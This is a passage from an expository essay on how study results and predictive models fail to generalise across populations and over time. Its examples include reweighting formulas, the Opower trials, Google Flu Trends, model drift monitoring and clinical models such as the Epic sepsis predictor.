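It isn't always obvious which characteristics to adjust for, and adjusting for the wrong one can make a good estimate worse. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out a way to decide, which they set out in *External Validity* (2014). They start from a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. They then add a marker, S, with an arrow to every variable that may come about differently in the two populations. In the age example, the diagram is

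$$S \rightarrow \text{age} \rightarrow \text{blood pressure} \leftarrow \text{drug}$$

The missing arrows represent assumptions. S has no arrow to blood pressure, which means we assume that people of the same age respond to the drug in the same way in both populations.

A set of measured variables Z is enough to adjust for if, once Z and the treatment are known, S gives no further information about the outcome. (The test ignores any arrows into the treatment, because the experimenter decides who gets it.) The effect in the target population is then

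$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

where the star marks the target population and do(x) means that someone sets the treatment to x. This is the reweighting formula again, for the whole distribution of outcomes instead of the average.

Pearl and Bareinboim use language skill as an example of a variable that analysts should not adjust for. Suppose half the people in each of two cities are young, so the drug's average effect is 6 points in both. In the trial's city, 80% of the young and 20% of the old speak English well. Nobody recorded age, so an analyst groups participants by language. The average effect is 8.4 points among good speakers, who are mostly young, and 3.6 among the rest. In the other city everyone speaks English well, because its schools teach it better. Reweighting by language gives 8.4 for that city, but the trial's unadjusted 6 is correct. In the diagram,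 S points to language skill, which has no effect on blood pressure, so the rules require no adjustment.

Populations can also differ in what happens after treatment starts. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points in people who take it, and 80% of the trial's patients take it when a doctor prescribes it. Prescribing the drug then lowers blood pressure by 8 points on average. If only 50% take it in the target population, the average drop there is 5 points. Here S points to taking the drug, and the correct formula replaces P\*(z) with P\*(z | x), the share of patients given a prescription who take the drug. The formula holds as long as no hidden factor influences both the prescription and taking the drug, or both taking the drug and blood pressure.

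Sometimes no formula exists. If S points directly to blood pressure, people in the target population may respond differently for reasons that nobody has identified. The drug could then have different effects there without any difference in the available data. In 2012 Bareinboim and Pearl proved that their procedure is complete, which means that if it finds no formula for a given diagram and the available data, none exists.

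The proofs depend on the diagram being correct. An analyst who doesn't know about the gene variant won't draw an arrow from S to it, and the prediction of 4.4 will then count as valid under the rules.

### Two trials and their target populations

ACTG 320, a trial of HIV drugs, enrolled 1,156 adults in the United States in 1996. Cole and Stuart (2010), in *Generalizing Evidence From Randomized Clinical Trials to Target Populations*, reweighted the participants to represent people who became infected with HIV in the United States in 2006. They used logistic regression to estimate each person's probability of selection into the trial, then weighted participants by the inverse of that probability. The estimated benefit was 12% weaker in the target population than in the trial. Cole and Stuart state that this result depends on having measured and correctly modelled whatever influenced both selection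 into the trial and the size of the effect.

CODIACS differed more from its target population. Women made up 42% of the trial's patients but 60% of the 389 similar patients whom Zou and colleagues found in All of Us, the national research programme. Reweighting by sex alone gives

$$0.40 \times 0.6 + 0.60 \times 4.6 \approx 3.0$$

compared with 2.2 points in the trial. Reweighting by race alone also gives about 3.0. A third of the trial's patients were Black, against 14% of the All of Us patients, and Black patients in the trial did no better with the new care than with usual care.

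Adjusting for several characteristics together requires a model, and the answer depends heavily on which one.

| Method | Extra fall in depression score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, unadjusted | 2.2 | |
| Regression trees | 2.6–2.7 | includes zero |
| Reweighting | 3.7 | −0.3 to 7.8 |
| Reweighting combined with regression | 5.0 | 1.1 to 9.0 |
| Zou and colleagues' fullest model | 5.1 | 0.4 to 9.8 |

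The largest estimate is nearly twice the smallest adjusted one. Zou and colleagues have some reason to prefer their own model. They simulated trials of 150 patients that differed strongly from the target population. Although every effect modifier was measured, the 95% intervals from reweighting contained the true effect only 60% of the time, and those from the combined method 37% of the time. The intervals from their own model contained it 96% of the time and were about twice as wide as those from the combined method.

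The simulation can't show whether CODIACS itself missed a modifier, so Zou and colleagues recalculated the result assuming that similar patients inside and outside the trial respond differently, by an uncertain amount. The interval then excluded zero only if they assumed that the trial's patients had benefited less than similar patients elsewhere. The evidence that the new care would help in the wider population is therefore fairly weak, even though the estimated benefit is more than double the trial's.

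### Predictions that researchers could check

Nobody has repeated ACTG 320 or CODIACS in its target population, so the corrected figures remain untested. American electricity companies, however, have run the same experiment many times, in which the company Opower mails households a report that compares their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggests ways to save. Allcott collected the results of 111 randomised trials of these reports, covering 8.6 million households, and used the first ten to predict the average saving in the next 101.

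The setting was promising for generalising because the first ten trials included 508,000 households in different parts of the country, and the reports hardly varied from place to place. Allcott also measured savings as a percentage of electricity use, since percentages varied less between sites than kilowatt-hours did.

Households in the first ten trials saved about 1.7%. Reweighting them to resemble the later households barely changed the estimate, giving 1.67%, and regression raised it to 1.92%. The actual average in the later trials was 1.26%. The regression predicted larger savings because homes with electric heating save more, and they made up 36% of the later homes against 12% of the earlier ones. In a national programme, these errors would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

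The problem was how sites came to take part. Utilities in environmentalist areas signed up sooner, and their customers responded more strongly. Many utilities began with their heaviest users, who had the most to save. For-profit utilities tended to join later and saw smaller effects, perhaps because their customers were less engaged. Household data contain little information about these factors. Although the data covered half a million households, they came from only ten sites, which left little evidence about how sites differ.

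Choosing many sites at random would average out the differences between them, both measured and unmeasured, but researchers can seldom do this. In an American evaluation of job training, the organisers approached 200 centres and 16 agreed to take part. *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts* (Bouyamourn, 2026) proposes using distributionally robust optimisation to choose sites that guard against a shift the researcher expects, for instance towards poorer schools. In simulations based on a school experiment in Tennessee and a microcredit study in Morocco, the method had lower average error than existing methods when the shift went in the expected direction. Unmeasured modifiers still add to the error.

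Allcott doesn't conclude that randomised trials are overrated. Trials at other sites predicted a site's savings better than non-experimental estimates from the site itself.

Psychologists have also repeated experiments in many places. In *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications*, Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler (2023) split the gap between an original result and its replication into four parts: chance and publication bias, differences in participants' measured characteristics, differences in measured intermediate steps (like pill-taking in the example above), and everything else. They found little sign that measured differences contributed much in the behavioural experiments they examined, although researchers whose findings fail to replicate often blame differences between the participants. Some of the studies were too noisy to tell, and others showed strong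 evidence of unmeasured modifiers.

In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) ran a larger test, using 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For each pair of sites that had tested the same hypothesis, they used the full data from one and only the participants' characteristics from the other to calculate a range that should contain the second site's result 95% of the time. They then checked whether the range contained the actual result. Ranges that ignored differences between sites missed the result too often, although the laboratories had followed the same procedure as closely as they could. Ranges adjusted for characteristics such as age, gender, education and income also missed too often, and some did worse than the unadjusted ones because the adjustment understated the remaining uncertainty.

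The measured differences were useful in another way. Jin and colleagues summarised them as

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\frac{\text{difference in the average of characteristic } \ell}{\text{its standard deviation}}\right)^2}$$

where L is the number of characteristics. The unexplained difference between two sites, measured in standard deviations of its own, was usually no larger than t. A researcher can therefore take the adjusted estimate and add and subtract t × s, where s is the standard deviation of what the measured characteristics leave unexplained. Suppose two sites differ by 0.3 standard deviations in age and 0.1 in education. Then t is about 0.22, and with s = 10 an adjusted estimate of 4.4 becomes a range from 2.2 to 6.6. In most cases such ranges contained the second site's result at least 95% of the time, and they were much narrower than ranges that allowed for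 the worst case.

Jin and colleagues explain this with a model in which many small accidents make sites differ, so that measured and unmeasured characteristics shift by similar amounts. They warn against using the method when the difference is deliberate, for example when one study recruits students and another middle-aged people. Opower spread from eager utilities to reluctant ones, and that difference didn't come from many small accidents either, so t would probably have been a poor guide there.

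### Are such corrections enough?

The reweighting formula is a theorem, and it works in simulations where its assumptions hold. It has also had some success with real data. Jin and colleagues cite a study of another set of repeated experiments in which adjusted estimates were right on average across sites, though they may have been far off at individual sites. But they also cite a study of welfare-to-work programmes in which differences in participants' characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

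Most of the failures therefore suggest a problem with the characteristics that researchers routinely record, not with the formula. Age, sex and income are easy to collect, but they may have little to do with why a treatment works, so the formula may still fail for someone who has only those data.

In *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022), the psychologist Tal Yarkoni made the broader argument that many studies claim more generality than their samples of people and stimuli allow. Psychologists want to draw conclusions about memory or moral judgement in general, but their statistics often treat only the participants as a sample, and treat the faces, stories or videos in the experiment as if there were no others. One of Yarkoni's examples is the finding that describing a face makes people worse at recognising it later. More than 30 laboratories repeated the original experiment, but they all used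 the same video of a robbery, so they tested many people's memory of only one face.

The problem is easy to see in the variance of an average effect over n people and m stimuli, if we ignore measurement noise:

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{people}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{stimuli}}^2}{m}$$

Suppose the effect has a standard deviation of 10 points between people and 3 points between videos. With 100 people and one video, the standard error is 3.2 points. With 10,000 people it is still 3.0, because adding people doesn't show how the effect varies between videos. With 100 people and 30 videos it falls to 1.1. Yarkoni recommended narrower claims, more varied experiments, and models that treat stimuli and sites as samples too.

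Lakens, Uygun Tunç and Tunç disagreed, arguing in *There Is No Generalizability Crisis* (2022) that scientists already have two established ways to judge how general a claim is, by trying to refute it and by looking for evidence that confirms it. They added that nobody can list every way of testing something like memory, so it makes no sense to ask for a representative sample of them. This is a good defence of making broad claims and then testing them, but it is less help to a health service that has to decide about a treatment before anyone has tested it on the patients in question.

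In *Random Effects Won't Solve the Problem of Generalizability* (2022), Bear and Phillips objected to using statistical models that treat stimuli as a sample to solve this problem. These models assume that the stimuli were drawn at random, but researchers select stimuli for a reason, so the stimuli they choose differ systematically from the rest.

Allcott's data show this for sites. Savings had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points across the 111 trials, so the average of ten randomly chosen sites would have a standard error of about 0.45/√10 = 0.14. With that standard error, the 95% interval around the reweighted prediction is roughly 1.4% to 1.9%, and the later sites averaged 1.26%, which is below it.

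## Why do findings and models stop holding as time passes?

The reweighting formula requires each group's share of the target population. A health service that wants to apply a trial's result in another city can survey the people who live there to estimate those shares, but for next year's patients it has to forecast the shares or assume that they will stay the same.

A health service can predict its patients' ages quite well, because everyone who will be over 65 in ten years is already over 55. For the drug that lowers blood pressure by 10 points in the young and 2 in the old, overestimating the future share of young people by 10 percentage points makes the predicted average effect only 0.8 points too large. But the formula also assumes that the effect within each group will stay the same. If a new medicine that interferes with the drug becomes popular, the drug could become less effective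 in both groups, and no survey of today's patients would reveal this.

Researchers could in principle choose sites at random, but they can't sample years at random because future years aren't available yet. They have to assume that future years will resemble some past years, and how reasonable that assumption is depends on how the world is changing.

### Cycles, gradual drift and sudden breaks

An analyst can repair an outdated result or model in three main ways. Reweighting changes how much each old case counts so that the mix of cases matches the present one. Recalibration keeps the model but adjusts its outputs to fit current conditions. Refitting estimates the model again from recent data.

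All three can work for a recurring cycle, because past data include earlier rounds of it. In the flu example, a patient with a fever had a 32% chance of having flu in October, when 5% of patients had it, and a 79% chance in January, when 30% did. The clinic doesn't need a new model for January. It can recalibrate the old one from the prevalence alone, using odds (a probability p divided by 1 − p):

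$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{odds of the new prevalence}}{\text{odds of the old prevalence}} = 0.474 \times \frac{0.429}{0.0526} \approx 3.86$$

Refitting a model works, provided that the data cover the whole cycle. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, trained the same neural network on a full year of weather data and on only three months. The errors of the network trained on three months rose and fell more regularly with the seasons and reached higher peaks.

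Gradual drift calls for regular refitting, which involves a trade-off between using recent data and using more data. For example, a clinic might see 100 patients a month and want to predict next month's rate of a complication, which is about 20% and rises by half a percentage point each month. The average of the past 12 months lags 3.25 points behind next month's rate and has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The average of the past three months lags by only 1 point, but its standard error is 2.3 points. The typical error from both sources combined is 3.4 points with 12 months of data, 2.5 with three months and 4.0 with one. Faster drift would favour a shorter period.

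After a sudden break, reweighting fails if the new conditions never occurred before, because there are no relevant old cases to count more heavily. Recalibration can help if the break moved every score in the same direction. Refitting works once enough new cases have accumulated, but until then the clinic has no reliable model. Some breaks happen only in the records. When hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, the codes changed but the illnesses did not, and clinical models performed worse. Translating the old codes into new ones can recover part of the lost performance without data from new patients.

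The kind of shift matters as well as its speed. In Freiesleben and Grote's example, loss of smell became a weaker sign of COVID-19 between 2020 and 2022 as new variants spread. Suppose that in both years 10% of people tested are infected and 2% of uninfected people have lost their sense of smell. If 50% of infected people have lost it in 2020, someone with this symptom has a 74% chance of being infected. If only 15% of infected people have lost it in 2022, the chance falls to 45%.

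The prevalence hasn't changed, so correcting for prevalence does nothing. Reweighting the 2020 records to match the symptoms people report in 2022 doesn't help either, because 74% of the 2020 patients who had lost their sense of smell were infected, however they are weighted. Recalibration can correct the average prediction, but if the model also uses other symptoms, it will still rank people who have lost their sense of smell too high. Only refitting on test results from 2022 corrects the weight the model gives to this symptom.

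### Results from a single year

Even if good and bad years come in a stable pattern, a study from one year can be a poor guide to the average year. Rosenzweig and Udry (2020) found in *External Validity in a Stochastic World* that returns to investment varied significantly over time for farming in India and Ghana, small businesses in Sri Lanka and schooling in Indonesia.

For India, Rosenzweig and Udry used seven years of data on farmers in six villages. Farmers who invest more at planting may differ from the rest in other ways, so comparing their profits directly could mislead. Rosenzweig and Udry therefore used the government's monsoon forecast, which changes how much farmers invest but shouldn't otherwise affect profits once the actual rainfall is taken into account. This let them estimate how the return to investment depends on rain. If the return rises by α for each extra unit of rain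 s, a perfectly measured one-year return lies within δ of the long-run average with probability

$$P\big(\,|s - \mathbb{E}(s)| \le \delta/|\alpha|\,\big)$$

If the return followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points from year to year, a one-year study would land within 30 points of the long-run average 45% of the time, however many farmers it covered. Rosenzweig and Udry put the actual probability at 5% in both India and Ghana. Even 5% is optimistic, because it leaves out sampling error and every shock other than rainfall. They found that changes in crop prices affected the estimates by similar amounts.

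Studying many places in one year doesn't solve the problem. The Ghanaian data covered 75 villages with different rainfall, but comparing villages within a year gave different estimates from following the same farmers over several years. One possible reason is that villages with more rain on average are also richer, so the comparison reflects differences in wealth as well as weather.

A single year may happen to be typical. Rosenzweig and Udry checked a well-known study of schooling in Indonesia and found that its estimate from one census year was close to the average for the decade. Another census year would have given a considerably higher estimate. If researchers can measure the important shocks, they can do better by treating years like the groups in the reweighting formula and averaging over a long record of rainfall or prices. This works only if future weather follows the same distribution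 as past weather, which climate change makes less certain.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used web searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. Its developers designed it to predict the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which usually arrive two weeks late. From 50 million search terms, they picked those that best matched 1,152 data points.

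With so many candidates, some terms will fit the past for reasons unrelated to flu. For example, the developers removed searches about high-school basketball because the basketball season coincides with the flu season. Such terms, called spurious features, fail when flu arrives at another time of year. The first version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season.

Google updated the program that year, but from August 2011 to September 2013 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. In early 2013 they were more than double the CDC's. Changes to Google's search engine are a likelier cause than alarming news coverage, which may have led healthy people to search for flu but can't explain two years of overestimates. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to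 people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Both changes could increase searches about flu without an increase in flu itself, which would be concept shift. Nobody outside Google can confirm this, because the company never published the 45 terms in the model.

Recalibration would have corrected much of the error, since one week's error helped predict the next. The average error was 0.49 percentage points for Google Flu Trends, 0.31 for a simple projection from the CDC's delayed figures, and 0.23 for a combination of the two that also used the program's recent errors. The searches therefore contained useful information. Replying to a letter about their analysis of the program, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) stress in *Twitter* that its problems are not inherent to research with big data.

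### How models age

Vela and colleagues tried to find out how common it is for models to get worse with age. They collected 32 datasets: flight delays at 15 airports, prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four clinics, and two weather series. They applied four standard types of model to each, which makes 128 pairs. In 20,000 simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data, let a random amount of time dT pass after the training date t₀, and compared its mean squared error (MSE) then with its error at the start:

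$$E_{rel}(dT) = \frac{MSE(t_0 + dT)}{MSE(t_0)}$$

Vela and colleagues observed degradation in 91% of the 128 model-dataset pairs. This figure is not the share of models in actual use that fail, and it does not measure how much accuracy the models lost, since the study gives no minimum rise in error that counts as degradation. It also depends heavily on two industries, because airports and stocks supplied 26 of the 32 datasets. The result is still worrying, because every model was accurate at first and the study excluded data with abrupt changes.

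On one dataset, a neural network worked well for about a year and then failed suddenly, while a linear model stayed accurate. Vela and colleagues conclude that the true causes of ageing lie in the models and not in the data, but a lasting rise in error also requires some change in the data, however hard it is to see. A fixed model has the same average loss for as long as the distribution of inputs and outcomes stays the same. The choice of model determines how much a change matters. A random forest, one of the four model types, predicts by averaging past outcomes, so it can't predict a stock price higher than any in its training data.

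Clinical models can lose almost all their predictive value over time. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) trained models on a public set of hospital records to imitate two commercial sepsis predictors, and some of them got worse as the years passed. The AUROC of a neural network built on the Epic model's inputs fell over a decade from 0.729 to 0.525, which is barely better than guessing.

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle point out in *Tracking Adaptation Time* that a model's accuracy can fall because the data have become harder to predict, rather than because the model is out of date. One way to tell which has happened is to train a new model on recent cases. If it does no better than the old one, refitting won't help.

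### Do findings about society expire?

The repairs described so far assume that analysts know which variables to watch. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, argues that social scientists often can't know this, because the future contains things that no earlier study could have measured. Before the Arab Spring of the early 2010s, for example, government censorship secured favourable media coverage, but it stopped doing so once enough people had internet access and phones with cameras. Studies from before the mid-2000s included no smartphone owners, so analysts can't correct them by giving smartphone owners more weight.

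Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, considers the problem worst for research on online behaviour, though he grants that most social science has more pressing sources of error. He cites experiments that researchers ran on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 and published in 2023. One of them replaced some users' recommended posts with a chronological feed. In the summer of 2021, under pressure from TikTok, Instagram moved to a feed that relied much more on recommendations, so by the time the result was published, nobody could repeat the experiment on Instagram as it had been in 2020.

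*Knowledge Decays* also describes a successful attempt to generalise. Whether parents have a third child depends partly on the sexes of their first two, which are a matter of chance. Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii used this fact, with data from 166 censuses in different countries and years, to estimate the effects of having more children. Once they had more than 50 censuses, they could generally predict the effect in others without bias. But if a country strictly enforced a two-child limit, the sexes of the first two children would no longer influence family size, and researchers could not foresee this from the earlier data.

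Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024), in *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, reply to a later version of Munger's argument. In that version, Munger argues that applying a finding requires knowledge of the target, but the target of a prediction is in the future, which nobody can know. Jang and colleagues answer that all causal claims rest on assumptions, even those from experiments, which usually require that one participant's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. They think it is also reasonable to assume that a light switch will work tomorrow, because people understand its mechanism. They also find social change less mysterious than Munger suggests, since it often comes from people learning and adapting, and researchers can study those people's incentives.

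Jang and colleagues add that a general idea can stay useful after specific estimates no longer hold. For example, the germ theory of disease gives doctors good reason to look for a microorganism, even though many diseases have other causes.

An old finding can still be useful if it explains a mechanism, but understanding a mechanism isn't enough to predict the size of an effect. Someone who knew that censorship works by keeping information from people might have predicted that smartphones would weaken it, but not by how much. A government or health service that has to estimate the size of an effect still needs recent data.

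Some findings hold even after a sudden change in conditions. For *The Generalizability of Online Experiments Conducted During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022) ran 33 replications of 12 earlier survey experiments during the pandemic. Most effects did not differ significantly from the earlier estimates, although this is weaker evidence than showing they were the same.

How long a finding stays useful also depends on how quickly researchers can produce it. According to Rubin, in *Contained Experiments, Reproducibility Crisis?, Six Types of Metascience, and Personal Predictions*, a newer preprint by Munger compares how fast experiments are run with how fast their subject changes. A company that tests a change to its website in a week can use the result before the site changes again, while academics who need three years to publish often can't use theirs before their subject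 has changed.

### Watching for drift

A model's operator can monitor its inputs, for instance by comparing this month's patients with those in the training data. This reveals a change in the mix of patients, but not whether the model makes more errors. Vela and colleagues found models that stayed accurate for years despite clear shifts in their data, so an alarm about inputs may be false. Monitoring inputs also misses any concept shift that leaves the inputs looking the same.

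Outcomes reveal the errors, but often arrive late. Suppose a model predicts which patients will die within 90 days of leaving hospital, and its error rate rises from 8% to 12% for patients discharged in January. The hospital can't finish counting those errors until about the end of April. Earlier counts are misleading because a death is known at once, while survival is confirmed only after 90 days. For the first three months, the only errors the hospital can find are deaths the model failed to predict.

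Chance can hide the rise for even longer. With 200 patients a month, an error rate of 8% has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. If the hospital investigates whenever the rate is more than two standard errors above normal, January's figures will trigger an investigation only about half the time. Weekly checks of 50 patients have a standard error of 3.8 points, nearly as large as the rise itself. Even if nothing had changed, they would produce at least one false alarm in about 90% of years.

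*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4), draws on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It found no consensus among practitioners on how often to check a model or what should trigger a new evaluation. Workshop participants also asked how to detect that a model has become stale, what baseline to compare it with, and how large a deviation should lead to action. True outcomes are often late, expensive or unavailable, and some effects appear only after long and expensive tracking. Using a model can also change the outcomes it predicts, and one participant asked how to measure drift when people act quickly on what monitoring finds. The report collects difficulties that practitioners and researchers described, so it can't show how often monitoring fails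 in practice.

With language models, there is also often no reference answer to judge an output against. Rao and colleagues note that an AI agent may produce different results when given the same task twice. An operator therefore has to repeat each test several times to distinguish a real change from ordinary variation.

The model may also change, because developers update the models they host. An accuracy figure can then become outdated even if users keep asking the same questions. James Zou, one of the researchers who studied such changes in OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4, told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very difficult to say whether the model was getting better or worse in general. Operators can rerun a fixed set of questions after every update to see whether the model's performance on them has changed. If users have started asking about other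 things, operators also need new questions, and someone has to work out the correct answers.

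## Why does generalisability matter when nobody is attacking?

The argument that generalisability matters in its own right, whether or not anyone attacks, has four premises:

1. People apply results to populations other than those studied.
2. Those populations differ from the ones studied, and keep changing, without anyone intending it.
3. Many results depend on something that differs.
4. An attack needs someone with a motive and with access to the model's inputs, and many uses have no such person.

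It follows from the first three premises alone that a result can mislead most of the people who rely on it even though the model behind it is secure. The positive predictive value of the screening test fell from 69% to 16% when it moved to a family practice, and no protection against tampering would have prevented that. The fourth premise matters for setting priorities, because benign shifts are the main danger if nobody is likely to attack.

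Freiesleben and Grote contrast a self-driving car with an epidemiologist who uses machine learning to estimate how a virus will spread. They consider protection against attacks vital for the car but irrelevant to the epidemiologist. Anyone can put an object in view of the car's cameras, and Freiesleben and Grote cite an experiment in which a coloured patch disabled a vision system of the kind such cars use. Their epidemiologist worries instead that the forecast will change how people behave. But an epidemic forecast also has to be accurate in regions and seasons that its data didn't cover. Google Flu Trends overestimated flu for two years, most likely because Google had changed its search engine.

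The contrast is a matter of degree. Someone could distort a flu forecast based on searches by flooding the search engine with flu queries, but they would have little to gain. A self-driving car has to cope with unfamiliar weather as well as attackers.

Clinical prediction is a good test of the premises because researchers have repeatedly measured how the same models perform at new hospitals. Some people in health care have motives to tamper with a model's inputs, but in the following cases researchers traced the failures to other causes.

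### One sepsis warning in many hospitals

Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model when it was tested at the University of Michigan. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only 843 (12%) involved sepsis. It did identify 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

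Differences between patients explain only part of this gap. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic relied on billing codes to decide who had sepsis. Epic also dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and ignored scores from after a clinician had stepped in. Singh didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong, but considered its definition of little clinical use. Epic's figure failed to hold partly because the two analyses defined sepsis differently, so the failure is weak evidence for the second premise.

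A comparison of nine hospitals in one network provides better evidence. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across them. The two lowest scores came from the hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of stays, and the two highest came from hospitals where it occurred in 4% to 5%. A change in prevalence alone doesn't affect AUROC, which compares patients who have sepsis with patients who don't, so the hospitals must also have differed in their patients or their care.

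Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. In a 2026 study, Wong and colleagues tested the second version at four health systems, all of which had adjusted it beforehand.

| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Correct alerts at that score | Sepsis cases without a reliable early score |
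|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, but large differences remained. If Michigan copied Emory's alert score of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. The last column covers patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. Their number depends partly on how quickly a hospital can draw and test blood, so it can vary between hospitals even when the patients are alike and nobody is attacking.

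### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. They trained a neural network on images from two of them, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. The network had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on images from the third, in Indiana.

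Even the 0.931 was misleading, because the same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. The combined score could exceed both because pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and only 1.2% of the NIH's.

AUROC is based on pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without. In the combined data, about 91% of the images with pneumonia come from Mount Sinai and 80% of those without it come from the NIH. In 73% of pairs, then, the image with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH. A program that knows only where each image came from ranks all these pairs correctly. It has to guess in the 25% of pairs where both images come from the same place, and it gets the last 2% wrong. Its expected AUROC is

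$$0.73 + 0.5 \times 0.25 \approx 0.86$$

Zech and colleagues tried such a rule, which used no X-rays. It scored 0.861 on the combined data, higher than their network scored within either hospital system.

A neural network can learn this rule from the images, since one network identified the hospital system an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. The hospital is then a spurious feature. To test its influence, Zech and colleagues built training sets in which pneumonia was either equally common in two hospital systems or about ten times as common in one. Networks trained on the unequal sets did better on new images from those two systems, but not on images from Indiana.

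Networks trained at only one of the two places performed about as well in Indiana as where they were trained. But Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the test could have missed a considerable drop. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* later reported a similar problem, with networks losing half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. The researchers had expected choosing training images from a single region to help, but performance still dropped.

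### Schizophrenia models in new trials

Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, tried to predict which patients with schizophrenia would be in remission after four weeks of treatment. They used 217 predictors and data on 1,513 patients from five international trials. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

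| Patients used for the test | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same patients who supplied the training data | 0.72 |
| Other patients from the same trial | 0.60 |
| Patients from a different trial | 0.54 |
| Patients from one trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 |

Only 3 of the 20 trial pairings gave results better than chance. Chekroud and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The patients may have differed too much between trials, the trials may not have recorded the information that matters (such as patients' social circumstances), or outcomes may depend on details of how each trial was run.

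But 12 of the 18 points of accuracy were lost between the first two rows, before the population had changed. That loss is due to overfitting, which means that the model learned accidental patterns in its training data. Only the last six points could be due to differences between trials.

Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, argue that overfitting could explain those six points too. They pooled 18 trials and drew training and test patients at random from the pool, so the two groups did not differ systematically. With 33 predictors, the type of model that Chekroud and colleagues had mainly used reached a balanced accuracy of 0.58. When Hieronymus and colleagues added 184 useless predictors, it fell to 0.54, the same as in the new trials. A combination of several models trained on 33 predictors reached 0.68 in three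 trials that weren't used to train it. They describe even this as far from clinically useful, and they don't rule out that differences between trials also mattered.

Predictions have also carried over between quite different groups of patients. In *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025) trained one model on 594 people with established schizophrenia and another on 323 people in their first episode of psychosis, then tested each model on the other group. The first model's balanced accuracy for predicting remission was 69.0% in its own group and 63.5% in the other. The second model's was 62.4% in its own group and 65.7% in the other.

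The schizophrenia studies therefore support the third premise less than Chekroud and colleagues' title suggests. The models failed on new patients, but that may have been because they had too many predictors for too few patients, rather than because of differences between the populations.

### Photographs the system could not read

Google's deep-learning system for detecting diabetic eye disease had a different kind of problem in Thailand. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) had compared an algorithm of this type with human graders on 25,326 photographs from the national screening programme, leaving out any that were too poor to grade.

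For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues then observed the system at 11 Thai clinics and interviewed the nurses. They found that social and physical conditions in the clinics affected the model's performance. According to Freiesleben and Grote, the model could not grade many of the photographs because nurses had taken them in poor light.

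A clinic can't tell from a system's accuracy on readable photographs how many of its own photographs will be readable. If a system is right about 95% of readable photographs, but one in five photographs is unreadable, only 76% of patients get a correct answer. Cameras also vary. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* lists seven camera models in Thailand's screening programme, with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels.

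A larger study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, had better results. It followed 7,651 Thai patients between December 2018 and March 2020, and the system was 94.7% accurate for disease that threatens sight. Retina specialists checked every image as a safeguard. The programme referred 31.5% of patients for further care, and unreadable images were one reason for referral. The system's accuracy could therefore hold up in ordinary screening, but the programme also needed a plan for patients whose photographs the system couldn't read.

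### Why such failures go unnoticed

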